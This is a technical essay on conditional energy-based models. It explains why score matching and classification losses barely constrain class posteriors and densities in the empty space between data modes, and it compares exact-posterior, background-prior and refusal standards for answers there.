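# Confident errors between training modes in conditional energy-based models

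## What does a conditional energy-based model learn?

A conditional energy-based model learns how likely an observation y is under a condition x. The condition might be a class label, such as a diagnosis, and the observation a list of measurements. A neural network outputs a single number for each pair, the energy E(x, y), which is lower when the observation is more likely under that condition. The model can be almost exact where training data are dense, but in the empty space between two clusters of data it can put nearly all its probability on the wrong class or generate observations that no data support.

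Energies become probabilities through an exponential and a division:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = ∫ exp(−E(x, y)) dy

The normalising constant Z(x) adds up exp(−E) over every possible observation, so that the total probability for a given x is one. Since y is continuous, p(y | x) is a density, or probability per unit of area or volume. Adding the same constant to every energy of one class multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so p(y | x) stays the same. Only relative energies therefore matter within one distribution, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. Lowering the energy of one region takes probability away from everywhere else.

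The advantage of this approach is that almost any regression network can serve as the energy, because its output does not have to integrate to one (Song and Kingma, 2021, *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*). The difficulty is computing the integral Z(x). In two dimensions, a computer can sum over a fine grid, but this is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, therefore can't be used directly. It looks for the parameters that make the training data most probable, and each step needs the gradient of log Z, which has to be estimated with fresh samples from the model.

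### A three-class example

A small example in the plane illustrates these quantities. The condition is one of three classes, 0, 1 and 2, each with a prior probability of one third. The observations form four round Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation 0.4 in both directions. Each cluster marks a mode, a region where probability concentrates. Class 0 has one mode at (2, 2), class 2 has one at (−2, −2), and class 1 has two equal modes at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The clusters sit at the corners of a square, with class 1 on one diagonal and classes 0 and 2 on the other.

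The layout fits the description of a benchmark in *Free Energy Manifold* (Park and Matsumoto, 2026). Park and Matsumoto built the benchmark to test inference in hybrid Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models that mix discrete and continuous variables. They trained on 30,000 points.

The true densities are known here, so the correct energies are also known, up to a constant for each class. For class 0, the energy can be d²/0.32, where d is the distance from y to the mode at (2, 2) and 0.32 is 2 × 0.4². Class 2 uses the same formula with its own mode. For class 1, exp(−E) is the sum of exp(−d²/0.32) over its two modes.

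| Class | Modes | Z | Energy at the origin | Density at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 1.005 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | 2.01 | 24.3 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | (−2, −2) | 1.005 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The origin lies at squared distance 8 from all four modes, so the density for class 0 there is exp(−8 / 0.32) / 1.005 = exp(−25) / 1.005, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Class 1 has the same density at the origin because its two modes each carry half of the class's probability.

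A sample of 30,000 points is very unlikely to include one near the origin. The chance that any point lands in a square of side 0.1 around the origin is about five in a billion, and the chance that any comes within distance 1 is about 4 per cent.

### Learning slopes instead of heights

The usual way around Z(x) is to fit the slope of the log density and leave its height alone. The score is that slope, the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to y. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Since Z(x) does not depend on y, it drops out of the gradient:

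score = ∇ log p(y | x) = −∇E(x, y)

Hyvärinen (2005) introduced score matching in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*. The method chooses the model whose score has the smallest average squared distance from the score of the data, and it does not use the normalising constant.

The score is the slope of the log density, so it doesn't show how high the density is. In the example, the score of class 0 at the origin is (12.5, 12.5), a large vector pointing towards (2, 2). The score of class 1 at the same point is zero because the contributions of its two modes cancel. The log density of class 1 is flat there because the origin is a saddle point between two peaks, yet the density is only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

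The score of the data is unknown, so the model's score can't be compared with it directly. Hyvärinen used integration by parts to obtain an objective that contains only derivatives of the model, but these include second derivatives, which take too much computation to be practical for large networks. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent introduced in 2011, avoids them. Training adds standard Gaussian noise z, scaled by σ, to a data point y. It then penalises the squared difference between the model's score at the noisy point y + σz and the target −z/σ, a vector that points back to the clean point. Any single target is unreliable, since many different clean points could have led to the same noisy point. But squared error is minimised by predicting the average target, which is exactly the score of the data distribution after blurring with noise of size σ.

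The number σ is the noise level, and no single choice of it works well. With a small σ the blurred distribution is nearly the true one, but the noisy points hardly leave the clusters. With a large σ they fill the gaps, and the clusters melt into each other. At σ = 2 the density of each class at the origin of the example is about 0.015, a billion times its true value. (The 0.4 in the example is the spread of the data themselves; training noise comes on top of it.)

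Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, therefore trained one network at many noise levels at once, with the level σ as an extra input. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used ten levels, from 1 down to 0.01, and weighted the error at each level by σ² so that the small levels would not dominate. Diffusion models grew out of the same objective. Song and Ermon's network outputs the score directly, while an energy-based version outputs a number E(x, y, σ) and gets the score by differentiating it. Park and Matsumoto's model does this with a small network that takes the observation, a learned vector for the class and an encoding of σ, and returns an energy.

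### Sampling and classifying with the same energy

A user can sample from such a model to see which observations are likely given a class. A different use is to find which class is likely given an observation.

Langevin dynamics is the standard way to sample. It starts from a random point and repeats one update many times:

new y = y − η ∇E(x, y) + √(2η) z

Here η is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the point toward lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling at a minimum. With small enough steps, and enough of them, the points end up distributed according to p(y | x).

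Langevin dynamics can need a very large number of steps when modes lie far apart. Song and Ermon tested it on two Gaussian clusters centered at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), which held one fifth and four fifths of the probability. Even with the exact scores, it sampled the clusters in the wrong proportions. They proposed annealed Langevin dynamics, which starts at the largest noise level σ, where the modes overlap, and lowers σ in stages. Each stage starts from the previous stage's samples. In the same test, this method recovered the correct proportions.

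For the class, Bayes' rule gives:

P(x | y) = P(x) exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes

This is the class posterior. It is a softmax, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling*, give each class its own bias in this softmax, equal (up to a shared constant) to the class's log prior minus log Z.

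That bias can make the class posterior wrong without affecting sampling. The posterior compares the energies of different classes at the same point, so it depends on the offset between classes, while sampling only compares the energies of one class at different points.

At the point (2, 2), the centre of class 0's cluster, the energies in the example are 0 for class 0, 49.3 for class 1 and 100 for class 2. Adding 60 to every energy of class 0 does not change its scores or its samples, because Z for class 0 shrinks by the same factor as exp(−E). But someone who cannot compute Z and applies the softmax to the raw energies would then compare 60, 49.3 and 100, and wrongly give class 1 a probability of more than 99.99 per cent.

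This problem occurs in practice. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) argued that earlier work could not provide a class posterior because it fitted a separate energy model to each class, each with its own unknown constant. One such model classified 49.1 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Their own model defines one joint energy over images and labels, so a single constant cancels out of the posterior. They trained that posterior directly as a classifier, and it reached 92.9 per cent accuracy. The comparison is loose because the two systems differ, but when they retrained their own model on the older class-by-class objective, its accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent.

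Score matching has the same gap because it recovers an energy only up to an additive constant (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026, *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*). Park and Matsumoto close this gap with a second training term, an ordinary classification loss on the labelled training points, computed at the smallest noise level. This loss trains the raw energies to include the missing log Z terms, so that a plain softmax over them gives the right class wherever there are data. All the posteriors they report come from this softmax.

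### Measuring the error in a posterior

The usual yardstick for a wrong posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. From a true distribution P to a model's distribution Q it equals

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k))

where the sum runs over the classes k and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose three classes each have a true probability of one third. A model that outputs (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has a divergence of 0.14, and one that outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) has a divergence of 1.98. If the model assigns the first and third classes a probability of one millionth each, the divergence is 8.1. It can grow without limit, because each further tenfold reduction in both probabilities adds about 1.5.

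Swapping P and Q changes the divergence for (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) to 0.99 and limits it to at most log 3, about 1.10, for any output. Measuring from the truth to the model penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Song and Kingma show that maximum likelihood also minimises the KL divergence in this direction, from the data distribution to the model, but over observations instead of classes.

### Two failures in the gap

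A model can make two kinds of error at a point like the origin. It can place probability mass where there should be almost none, so that sampling from class 1 yields points halfway between its clusters. It can also give a wrong class posterior where there are no data. For instance, it might assign class 1 a probability near one when the three classes have equal priors and equal densities at that point, which makes the correct probability one third for each.

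Small edits to the energies in the example can produce either of these failures without the other. Lowering the energy of class 1 by 10 units inside a square of side 0.1 around the origin raises the density of class 1 there about 22,000-fold, to 3 × 10⁻⁷. That density is still so low that 30,000 samples from the class would have roughly a one in ten thousand chance of including a point in the square. But the posterior probability of class 1 at the origin is now 99.99 per cent.

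If we instead undo that edit and lower the energies of all three classes by 23 units in the same square, the differences between classes do not change, so the posterior stays correct. But the density of each class at the origin rises to about 0.13, more than a tenth of its value at the centre of class 0's cluster, and dozens of every 30,000 samples land in the square, which should be empty. Clean-looking samples and a correct posterior are therefore not evidence of each other.

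Researchers already knew that energy-based models sometimes assign low energy to inputs far from any data. Park and Matsumoto similarly distinguish their own finding from this related problem. They describe a ridge of low energy that joins two modes of the same class, which they call the mode-bridge artifact, and measure its damage in the class posterior.

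## What is the right answer at a point where no data fall?

A perfectly calibrated model can give any answer at a point where no observations fall, such as the origin in the example, because calibration only requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies among observations. Of all the observations to which a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.8, for instance, about 80 per cent should belong to class 1.

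*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier as calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same prediction, the classes occur in the predicted proportions "almost surely". The "almost surely" condition exempts any set of inputs with probability zero. Calibration error is an average over the data, so a region counts only in proportion to the data that fall in it. In the three-class example, a square of side 0.1 around the origin holds about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ of the data. If a model outputs the exact posterior everywhere, changing its answer inside that square to 100 per cent class 1 raises its calibration error from zero to less than a trillionth.

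Calibration is a weak requirement even where data are plentiful. A model that outputs one third for every class at every point is perfectly calibrated in the example, because each class makes up a third of the data. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) therefore separates the usual averaged measure, in which over-confidence in one place can cancel under-confidence in another, from the error at a single input. The second matters in the gap, but nobody can observe it from one labelled example. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines calibration only for a finite set of predictions, whose probabilities must add up to the number of events that occur. By that definition a lone prediction of one third can never be calibrated, since the number of events is either zero or one.

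A very small average error doesn't help either. If the KL divergence from the true posterior to the model's averages Δ over the data, a region with a share q of the data can have an average divergence as large as Δ/q. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two probabilities to the square root of half the divergence, so the typical error in the region is at most √(Δ/(2q)). *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) derives this bound for language models and a finite set of prompts, but the argument is general. Park and Matsumoto measured an average divergence of about 10⁻⁷ on data for their model without the off-data penalty. For the small square's share of the data, this gives a bound above 500, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a typical error below 0.1 in the square would require an average divergence of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

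Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, has the same limitation. When the test data differ from the calibration data, the guaranteed frequency falls by up to twice the total variation distance between them, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025). That distance is 1 when the test data all fall in a region the calibration data never reach, so no guarantee remains. *CrystalJev* (2026) reports a much milder case from materials discovery, where sets designed to cover 90 per cent of true labels covered 87 per cent in later rounds of candidates. Calibrating on a random slice of the candidates restored 90 per cent coverage, but this requires labels from the new region.

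The standard for answers in the gap must therefore come from somewhere else. The main candidates are the exact posterior of the process that generated the data, the class prior, and refusing to answer.

### The exact posterior

If the process that generates the data is known, Bayes' rule gives one answer at every point with positive density, however low. Someone who trusts that process cannot expect to make better decisions with a different answer. This answer, the exact posterior, is a full distribution, which a Bayesian network needs to update its other variables. Park and Matsumoto use this standard when they treat the true posterior at the midpoint as uniform by symmetry.

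The example shows how far that uniform answer extends. Consider the line between the two modes of class 1, which consists of the points (a, −a) with a running from −2 to 2. The squared distance from such a point to (2, −2) is 8 − 8a + 2a², and to (−2, 2) it is 8 + 8a + 2a². To each of the other two modes it is 8 + 2a². After division by 0.32, the terms that all four modes share cancel. What remains is a weight of 1 for class 0, 1 for class 2, and the average of exp(25a) and exp(−25a) for class 1, which is cosh(25a). So

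P(class 1 | (a, −a)) = cosh(25a) / (cosh(25a) + 2)

This formula and the figures below come from a calculation on the example, not from Park and Matsumoto's experiments. The probability of class 1 is 0.33 at a = 0, 0.75 at a = 0.1 and 0.97 at a = 0.2, although the mode is at a = 2. It passes 0.5 at a = 0.053 and 0.99 at a = 0.24. So a model that is more than 99 per cent confident in class 1 is right on 88 per cent of the line between the modes.

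The three classes are equally likely only at the origin. At (1, 0), where there is also practically no training data, class 0 has a probability of two thirds and class 1 one third, because the two nearest modes are equally far away and the one from class 1 contains only half of its class. The width of the near-uniform region is proportional to the square of the clusters' standard deviation, so reducing that from 0.4 to 0.2 would make the region a quarter as wide. By this standard, a training penalty that pushes the posterior towards uniform throughout the empty region is wrong almost everywhere in it.

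The weakness of the exact posterior is that it depends on the extreme tails of the clusters. The origin lies seven standard deviations from every mode. If the two clusters of class 1 were 5 per cent wider than the others, the exact posterior for class 1 at the origin would be 0.82 instead of 0.33. This does no harm in a synthetic benchmark, where the designer specified the densities, but with real data nobody has checked that the tails are Gaussian at that distance.

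Höltgen makes the more basic objection that even supposedly objective probabilities depend on a model. His example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular mutation, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have arrived at another one. On this view, an exact posterior exists only relative to a chosen description of the process. The objection is fair for medicine but has less force for a benchmark that fixes the description in advance.

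### A return to the prior

An observation from a region about which nothing is known should not change beliefs about the class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that a common type of classifier, built from piecewise linear functions, almost always makes high-confidence predictions in such regions. They argued that a classifier should have low confidence there.

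Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, turned this demand into a probability model. They assume that an observation y comes either from the data distribution or from a background distribution whose labels are uniform over the M classes. If λ is the prior odds of background against data, the probability of class k is

P(k | y) = [P(k | y, data) p(y | data) + (λ/M) p(y | background)] / [p(y | data) + λ p(y | background)]

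The formula returns the ordinary posterior where the data density is much larger than λ times the background density, and 1/M where it is much smaller.

A tiny background is enough to change the answer in the gap. Suppose one observation in a million comes from a uniform background over a 9 by 9 square around the origin. Its density, including the weight, is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 900 times the density of the data at the origin.

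| a | Exact posterior of class 1 | With a one-in-a-million background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.9998 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probability of class 1 now stays below one half until a is about 0.33, six times as far out as before. The background density exceeds the data density until a is about 0.38. At the modes, the background changes the posterior by less than one part in ten million.

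I think of the strongest argument for the background as one about evidence.

An observation near the origin is a sign that it came from somewhere else, because the example's own densities are almost zero there. We can't rule out the background from the training set either, because a sample of 30,000 would contain 0.03 background points on average and would almost certainly look the same without them. Insisting on the exact posterior in the gap amounts to claiming to know that foreign observations are rarer than about one in a billion, since at that weight the crossing point falls back to a = 0.07.

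The drawback is that the answer now depends on a number that the data don't determine. With a background weight of one in a thousand, the probability of class 1 passes one half at a = 0.70. Meinke and Hein set λ to 1 in their experiments, which would move the crossing to a = 1.23 and lower the probability of class 1 at its own mode to 0.95. They write that λ should in principle reflect the potential harm from over-confident predictions. In a strictly Bayesian calculation, though, λ is a belief about how often foreign inputs arrive, and harm is considered only when someone decides what to do.

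The uniform labels are also a choice, and they match the prior only when all classes are equally common. If a disease affects 1 per cent of patients, uniform labels would give every strange reading a 50 per cent chance of meaning disease. Replacing 1/M with each class's prior probability fixes this.

The formula also needs an accurate estimate of the data density in the gap. If a model has already placed too much probability between two modes, the background no longer dominates there. Meinke and Hein used mixtures of Gaussians for both densities because they could control how these behave far from the data. They proved that the class probabilities approach 1/M as the distance from the training data grows, if every background component is wider than every data component. But the guarantee holds only beyond a certain distance, and points in a gap between two clusters may be closer to the data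 than that.

### Refusing to answer

A probability of one third for each class can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence, and a doctor would want to know which. The case for refusal is that a class posterior cannot distinguish the two, so the model should flag the input and let a person decide or gather more information.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty does not reliably distinguish ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, contain objects from several classes. Classifiers are rightly unsure how to label these photographs, even though they come from the training distribution. The classifiers' uncertainty separated them from pictures of unfamiliar classes with a score of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is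 guessing and 1 is perfect.

The classic rule for refusal is to fit a density to the inputs and decline to predict wherever it is low. In the example, the rule could be to refuse at any point more than 2.1 from every mode. This would reject at most one genuine observation in a million, and the refusal region would cover the line between the modes of class 1 up to a = 0.51. The exact posterior is above 99 per cent on most of that stretch, so a user who trusts the example's densities would lose many correct answers by refusing. A refusal also leaves a Bayesian network without the distribution it needs for its next step.

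### Why low density can't define "off-data"

A deeper problem with the refusal rule is that density depends on the measurement scale. Suppose the logarithm of a blood value follows a standard Gaussian distribution. On the original scale, the density is 0.28 at a value of 0.1 and 0.16 at a value of 2, so 2 looks more unusual. On the logarithmic scale, the densities are 0.03 and 0.31, so the order reverses even though the patients and their blood are the same.

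The reason is the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function f converts y to new coordinates, then

new density at f(y) = old density at y / |det J(y)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around y. Squeezing a region raises its density. In the example, new coordinates that shrink lengths near the origin about 155,000-fold would make the density there equal to that at the centre of class 0's cluster. The class posterior would not change, because every class's density gains the same factor.

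*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that, for nearly any ranking of points, some continuous invertible change of coordinates produces densities in that order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The paper also constructs an image in which most pixels are close to black and a few are white. A perfect density model marks a shade of dark grey as the anomaly, because the white pixels fall in such a narrow range of colour values that their density is as high as that of the black ones.

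The density rule had already failed on ordinary images, without such contrived coordinates. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model used 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures and only 2.39 for the house numbers, so it gave the house numbers a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, their density was higher by an average factor with nearly a thousand digits. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way.

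Researchers have since tried many corrections, including likelihood ratios, adjustments for image complexity and tests of whether an input's density is typical of the training data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several. Typicality matters because a region of high density can hold almost no probability, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out. For example, the density of a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell far from it.

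Part of the explanation is that simple images get high densities. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity for a model M, training distribution P and unfamiliar distribution Q. The average log density of P's samples minus that of Q's equals

KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Even if M fits P perfectly, the total can be negative when Q has much lower entropy than P. Kim and Yoon added noise to each test image, with more noise for images that resembled the training set less, and this restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It also worked when they replaced the images with noise alone. The density was therefore responding to entropy, and the separate measure of resemblance supplied the information about which images were unfamiliar.

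Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the data density by an explicit background density. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Li and colleagues reach the same ratio from Bayes' rule, since the probability that a point came from elsewhere depends on this ratio and not on the data density alone. In their example, the data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and the points from elsewhere follow a Gaussian centred at 2. The model that best separates the two is a Gaussian centred infinitely far to the left, which describes the data very badly.

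Meinke and Hein's formula uses this same ratio, so it offers a workable definition in which a point is off-data if it has higher density under the background distribution than under the data distribution. The choice of background still depends on the coordinates, since a distribution that is uniform over a square is no longer uniform after taking the logarithm of each coordinate. But this definition makes the choice an explicit assumption that others can dispute.

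A model that is certain of class 1 at the origin, the midpoint, is wrong by any of these standards. The exact posterior and the background model both give class 1 a probability of one third there, and a refusal rule would decline to answer. Park and Matsumoto can therefore measure the KL divergence at the midpoint without settling which standard is right. But at a = 0.2, the same certainty is off by 0.03 under the exact posterior and by 0.65 under the model with a one-in-a-million background.

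## Why does training say so little about the space between modes?

A model that gives class 1 a probability near 1 at the origin is clearly wrong, but ordinary training hardly penalises this error. The usual methods correct the energy where data, noisy copies of data or samples from the model fall, and at the lowest noise level almost none of these fall between the modes.

Park and Matsumoto train their full model with two losses besides score matching and the classification loss. One pushes the learned class vectors apart and does not involve the observations. The other is the off-data penalty, which their baseline leaves out. They attribute the mode-bridge artifact to the smoothness of the network and the lack of any training signal between the modes. How much of this signal is missing depends on the training method and the noise level.

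### Errors count in proportion to the data

Score matching minimises the Fisher divergence between the data distribution p and the model q:

F(p ‖ q) = ½ ∫ p(y) ‖∇ log p(y) − ∇ log q(y)‖² dy

The factor p(y) multiplies the squared error at each point, so an error counts only as much as the data density there.

A local error in the energy shows how little training constrains the model between modes. Suppose a model of the three-class example is exact except within 0.5 of the origin, where its energy for class 1 is too low. The error is 10 units at the origin and falls linearly to zero at the edge of this disc. The model's score for class 1 is then off by 20 in magnitude throughout the disc, which is more than the magnitude of class 0's score at the origin. At the origin, the model gives class 1 a posterior probability of 99.99 per cent, when the correct value is one third.

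But the disc contains only about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ of class 1's probability, so the Fisher divergence is ½ × 20² × 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. (This and the other figures for the example are direct calculations, not experimental results.) A training set with 10,000 points of class 1 has roughly a one in 100,000 chance of including a point in the disc. Without such a point, the dent does not change the loss on clean data at all.

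### Mode blindness

The same weighting hides the relative mass of well-separated modes. The score of a mixture is an average of the scores of its modes:

∇ log p(y) = Σ rₖ(y) ∇ log pₖ(y)

Here pₖ is the density of mode k, and rₖ(y) is the probability that a point at y came from that mode. Near the centre of one mode, rₖ is almost exactly 1 for that mode and almost 0 for the rest, whatever their overall weights. The weights therefore have almost no effect on the score wherever one mode dominates. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, point out that this holds for any number of modes, Gaussian or not.

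A standard illustration compares two mixtures of the same two Gaussians on a line, centred at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1. One mixture gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other reverses the weights.

| y | Score, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Density, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −3.998 | −4.000 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
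| 0 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 4.000 | 3.998 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.32 |

The two scores point in opposite directions at the midpoint, but they differ by more than 1 only within 0.35 of it. Fewer than two data points in a million fall in that interval, so the Fisher divergence between the distributions is about 0.00001, although their KL divergence is 0.83. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) plots the Fisher divergence for this case as the second distribution's weights vary, and the curve is indistinguishable from a flat line at zero.

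In the three-class example, the modes of class 1 are even further apart relative to their width. A model that gave them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 each would have a Fisher divergence of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Score matching can also fail to detect a mode that is absent from the data. Wenliang and Kanagawa compared data from a single Gaussian with a model that had a second, distant Gaussian. Even with 99.9 per cent of the model's probability in the second Gaussian, where there were no data, the Fisher divergence was only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

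In these cases the divergence is tiny but still positive, so in principle the correct weights give the lowest loss. But Zhang and colleagues prove that when the modes occupy separate regions with zero density between them, the Fisher divergence is zero for every choice of weights. They also trained a neural energy model on four Gaussians at the corners of a square, with weights from 0.1 to 0.4. The KL divergence from the data to the model was 3.52, compared with 0.11 for a model with the right four shapes and equal weights.

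Adding up the score along a path from one mode to the other gives the difference in log density between them, so errors in the score along that path change the relative height of the modes, and with it their weights, unless the errors cancel. They cancel for the dent at the origin, because the score is wrong by equal and opposite amounts on the two sides. A model can therefore have exactly the right weights and still have the wrong density between the modes.

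### How much more data score matching needs

With unlimited data, score matching still converges to the right distribution. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (Koehler, Heckett and Risteski, 2022) shows that it can need exponentially more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. This can happen when the distribution has a sparse cut and the model is flexible enough to raise one side of the cut relative to the other. A sparse cut is a boundary, such as the gap between two modes, that divides the distribution into two large parts but has very little probability near it.

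For a distribution with two modes at −a and a, each about one unit wide, the variance of the score matching estimate provably exceeds that of maximum likelihood by at least a constant times exp(a²/8). Moving the modes from ±5 to ±10 raises this bound about 12,000-fold. The result holds in the limit of large samples and for one direction in parameter space, the one that shifts probability mass between the modes.

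Koehler and colleagues tested the flexibility condition by fitting 100,000 samples from the two-mode distribution with and without a parameter that could shift mass between the modes. When the model had this parameter, score matching became much worse than maximum likelihood as the modes moved apart, but score matching did nearly as well when the parameter was absent. A neural network is closer to the model with the parameter. They trained one with 2,048 hidden units for 300,000 steps, drawing fresh samples throughout so that it could not memorise a small training set. When the two modes were far apart, the network learned both shapes almost perfectly but got their relative weights wrong.

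The KL divergence from the data to the model is at most the excess score matching loss times a constant. This constant depends on the learned model and grows exponentially as the modes separate, so the distribution can have a large error even when the excess loss looks negligible. The same constant governs how slowly Langevin dynamics moves between modes, so distant modes make both learning from scores and sampling harder.

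### The offset between classes

Score matching also cannot determine the energy offsets between classes in a conditional model, even with more data, because adding a constant to all the energies of one class leaves the score matching loss unchanged at every noise level. Only the classification loss can determine these offsets.

The classification loss for a labelled point is the negative log of the model's probability for the correct class. If we add a constant c(k) to the energies of class k, the derivative of the average training loss with respect to c(k) is the share of training points in class k minus the model's average probability for class k. These two quantities are equal at a minimum. In principle, this fixes the offsets c(k), up to a shared constant that does not affect the posterior.

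Training fixes the classes' relative energies more firmly when the classes overlap more in regions with data. In the three-class example they hardly overlap, because neighbouring modes are ten standard deviations apart. Lowering the energy of class 1 by 5 units everywhere moves the boundary between class 1 and its neighbours by only half a standard deviation. The average classification loss rises by less than 0.00001, and the model still has about a 90 per cent chance of classifying all 30,000 training points correctly. At the origin, however, the posterior probability of class 1 rises from 33 per cent to 98.7 per cent.

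The classification loss therefore constrains the gap only weakly, even when the shape of every class is perfect, and it constrains a local dent even less. The dent at the origin would raise the expected classification loss by less than 10⁻⁸, because observations from the other classes are as rare there as those from class 1.

### Mode weights at higher noise levels

In practice, these models are trained on noisy data as well as clean data. Noise widens the modes until they overlap, and their weights then affect the score in places with plenty of noisy data. In the example with Gaussians at −5 and 5, adding noise with σ = 5 raises the Fisher divergence between the mixtures with the two sets of weights from 0.00001 to about 0.01. With the σ² weighting that Song and Ermon use, this difference contributes about 0.26 to the loss.

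Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turn this reply into a theory. They consider two fixed modes, with a share γ of the probability in the second, and let γ* be the true share. Their diffusion score sensitivity index is

L(γ*) = the smallest value, over all γ, of D(γ, γ*) / (γ − γ*)²

where D is the squared difference between the scores for γ and γ*, averaged over the data and all noise levels. It follows that

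(γ − γ*)² ≤ D(γ, γ*) / L(γ*)

A small score error guarantees accurate weights only when the index is large. Otherwise, the weights can be badly wrong even if the loss is low.

Their first main theorem covers any mixture of two modes. It concerns estimating γ from the score at every point, observed with random error. The theorem assumes that different weights produce clearly different scores at some intermediate noise level and nearly identical scores without noise. Under these and some technical conditions, the lowest worst-case squared error achievable at the intermediate level is at most half the lowest achievable with only the clean score.

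This is consistent with the rule in information theory that adding noise to samples can never make them more informative about γ. Dennehy and colleagues explain that the extra information is in the noisy score, not the noisy samples. However, the theorem gives little indication of how often its assumptions hold, and they concede that nobody can verify this computationally.

The second, more concrete theorem gives an explicit lower bound on L(γ*) for two Gaussians with unit covariance and a particular noise schedule. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it requires weights that stay away from 0 and 1, and it is useful only if the final noise is strong enough to merge the modes. Dennehy and colleagues also computed the index numerically for modes nine standard deviations apart. They report a minimum of 0.37 in the text and 0.27 in a figure caption, so the squared error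 in the weight is at most about three or four times the score error.

A noise schedule determines how much of the process is spent at each noise level, and it can undo the benefit. The weights affect the score only over a limited range of levels. If little of the process is spent in this range, the range makes up a small share of the average, and the index shrinks roughly in proportion.

Dennehy and colleagues tested this on compressed versions of handwritten ones and eights, where the true share of ones was 0.4. With a standard schedule, the generated samples matched that share to within 1 per cent. With a schedule designed to cut the index by a factor of ten, the share had a relative error of 31 per cent, although the individual digits looked about as good. On Gaussian mixtures, low-index schedules gave worse weights even when the sampler used the exact scores, because the sampler took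 only 100 steps and its step errors mattered more. The centres and shapes of the modes remained accurate.

In *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, Luo and Hashemi (2026) found the same contrast in a conditional model. Their model predicts a number from a list of inputs, and each list has two possible answers of opposite sign. At any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights of the two answers vanishes as the answers move apart. But when they summed the loss over all noise levels, score matching became as efficient as maximum likelihood for large samples, provided that the noise at the final level eventually drowned out the signal.

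The reason is that the score error, suitably weighted and summed over the noise levels, equals the KL divergence between the clean data and the model, minus the KL divergence that remains at the noisiest level. But Luo and Hashemi assume that the data follow their formula, which leaves only the regression coefficients and the weights to learn. Once those are right, the formula also determines the density between the two answers, whereas a neural network has no such formula.

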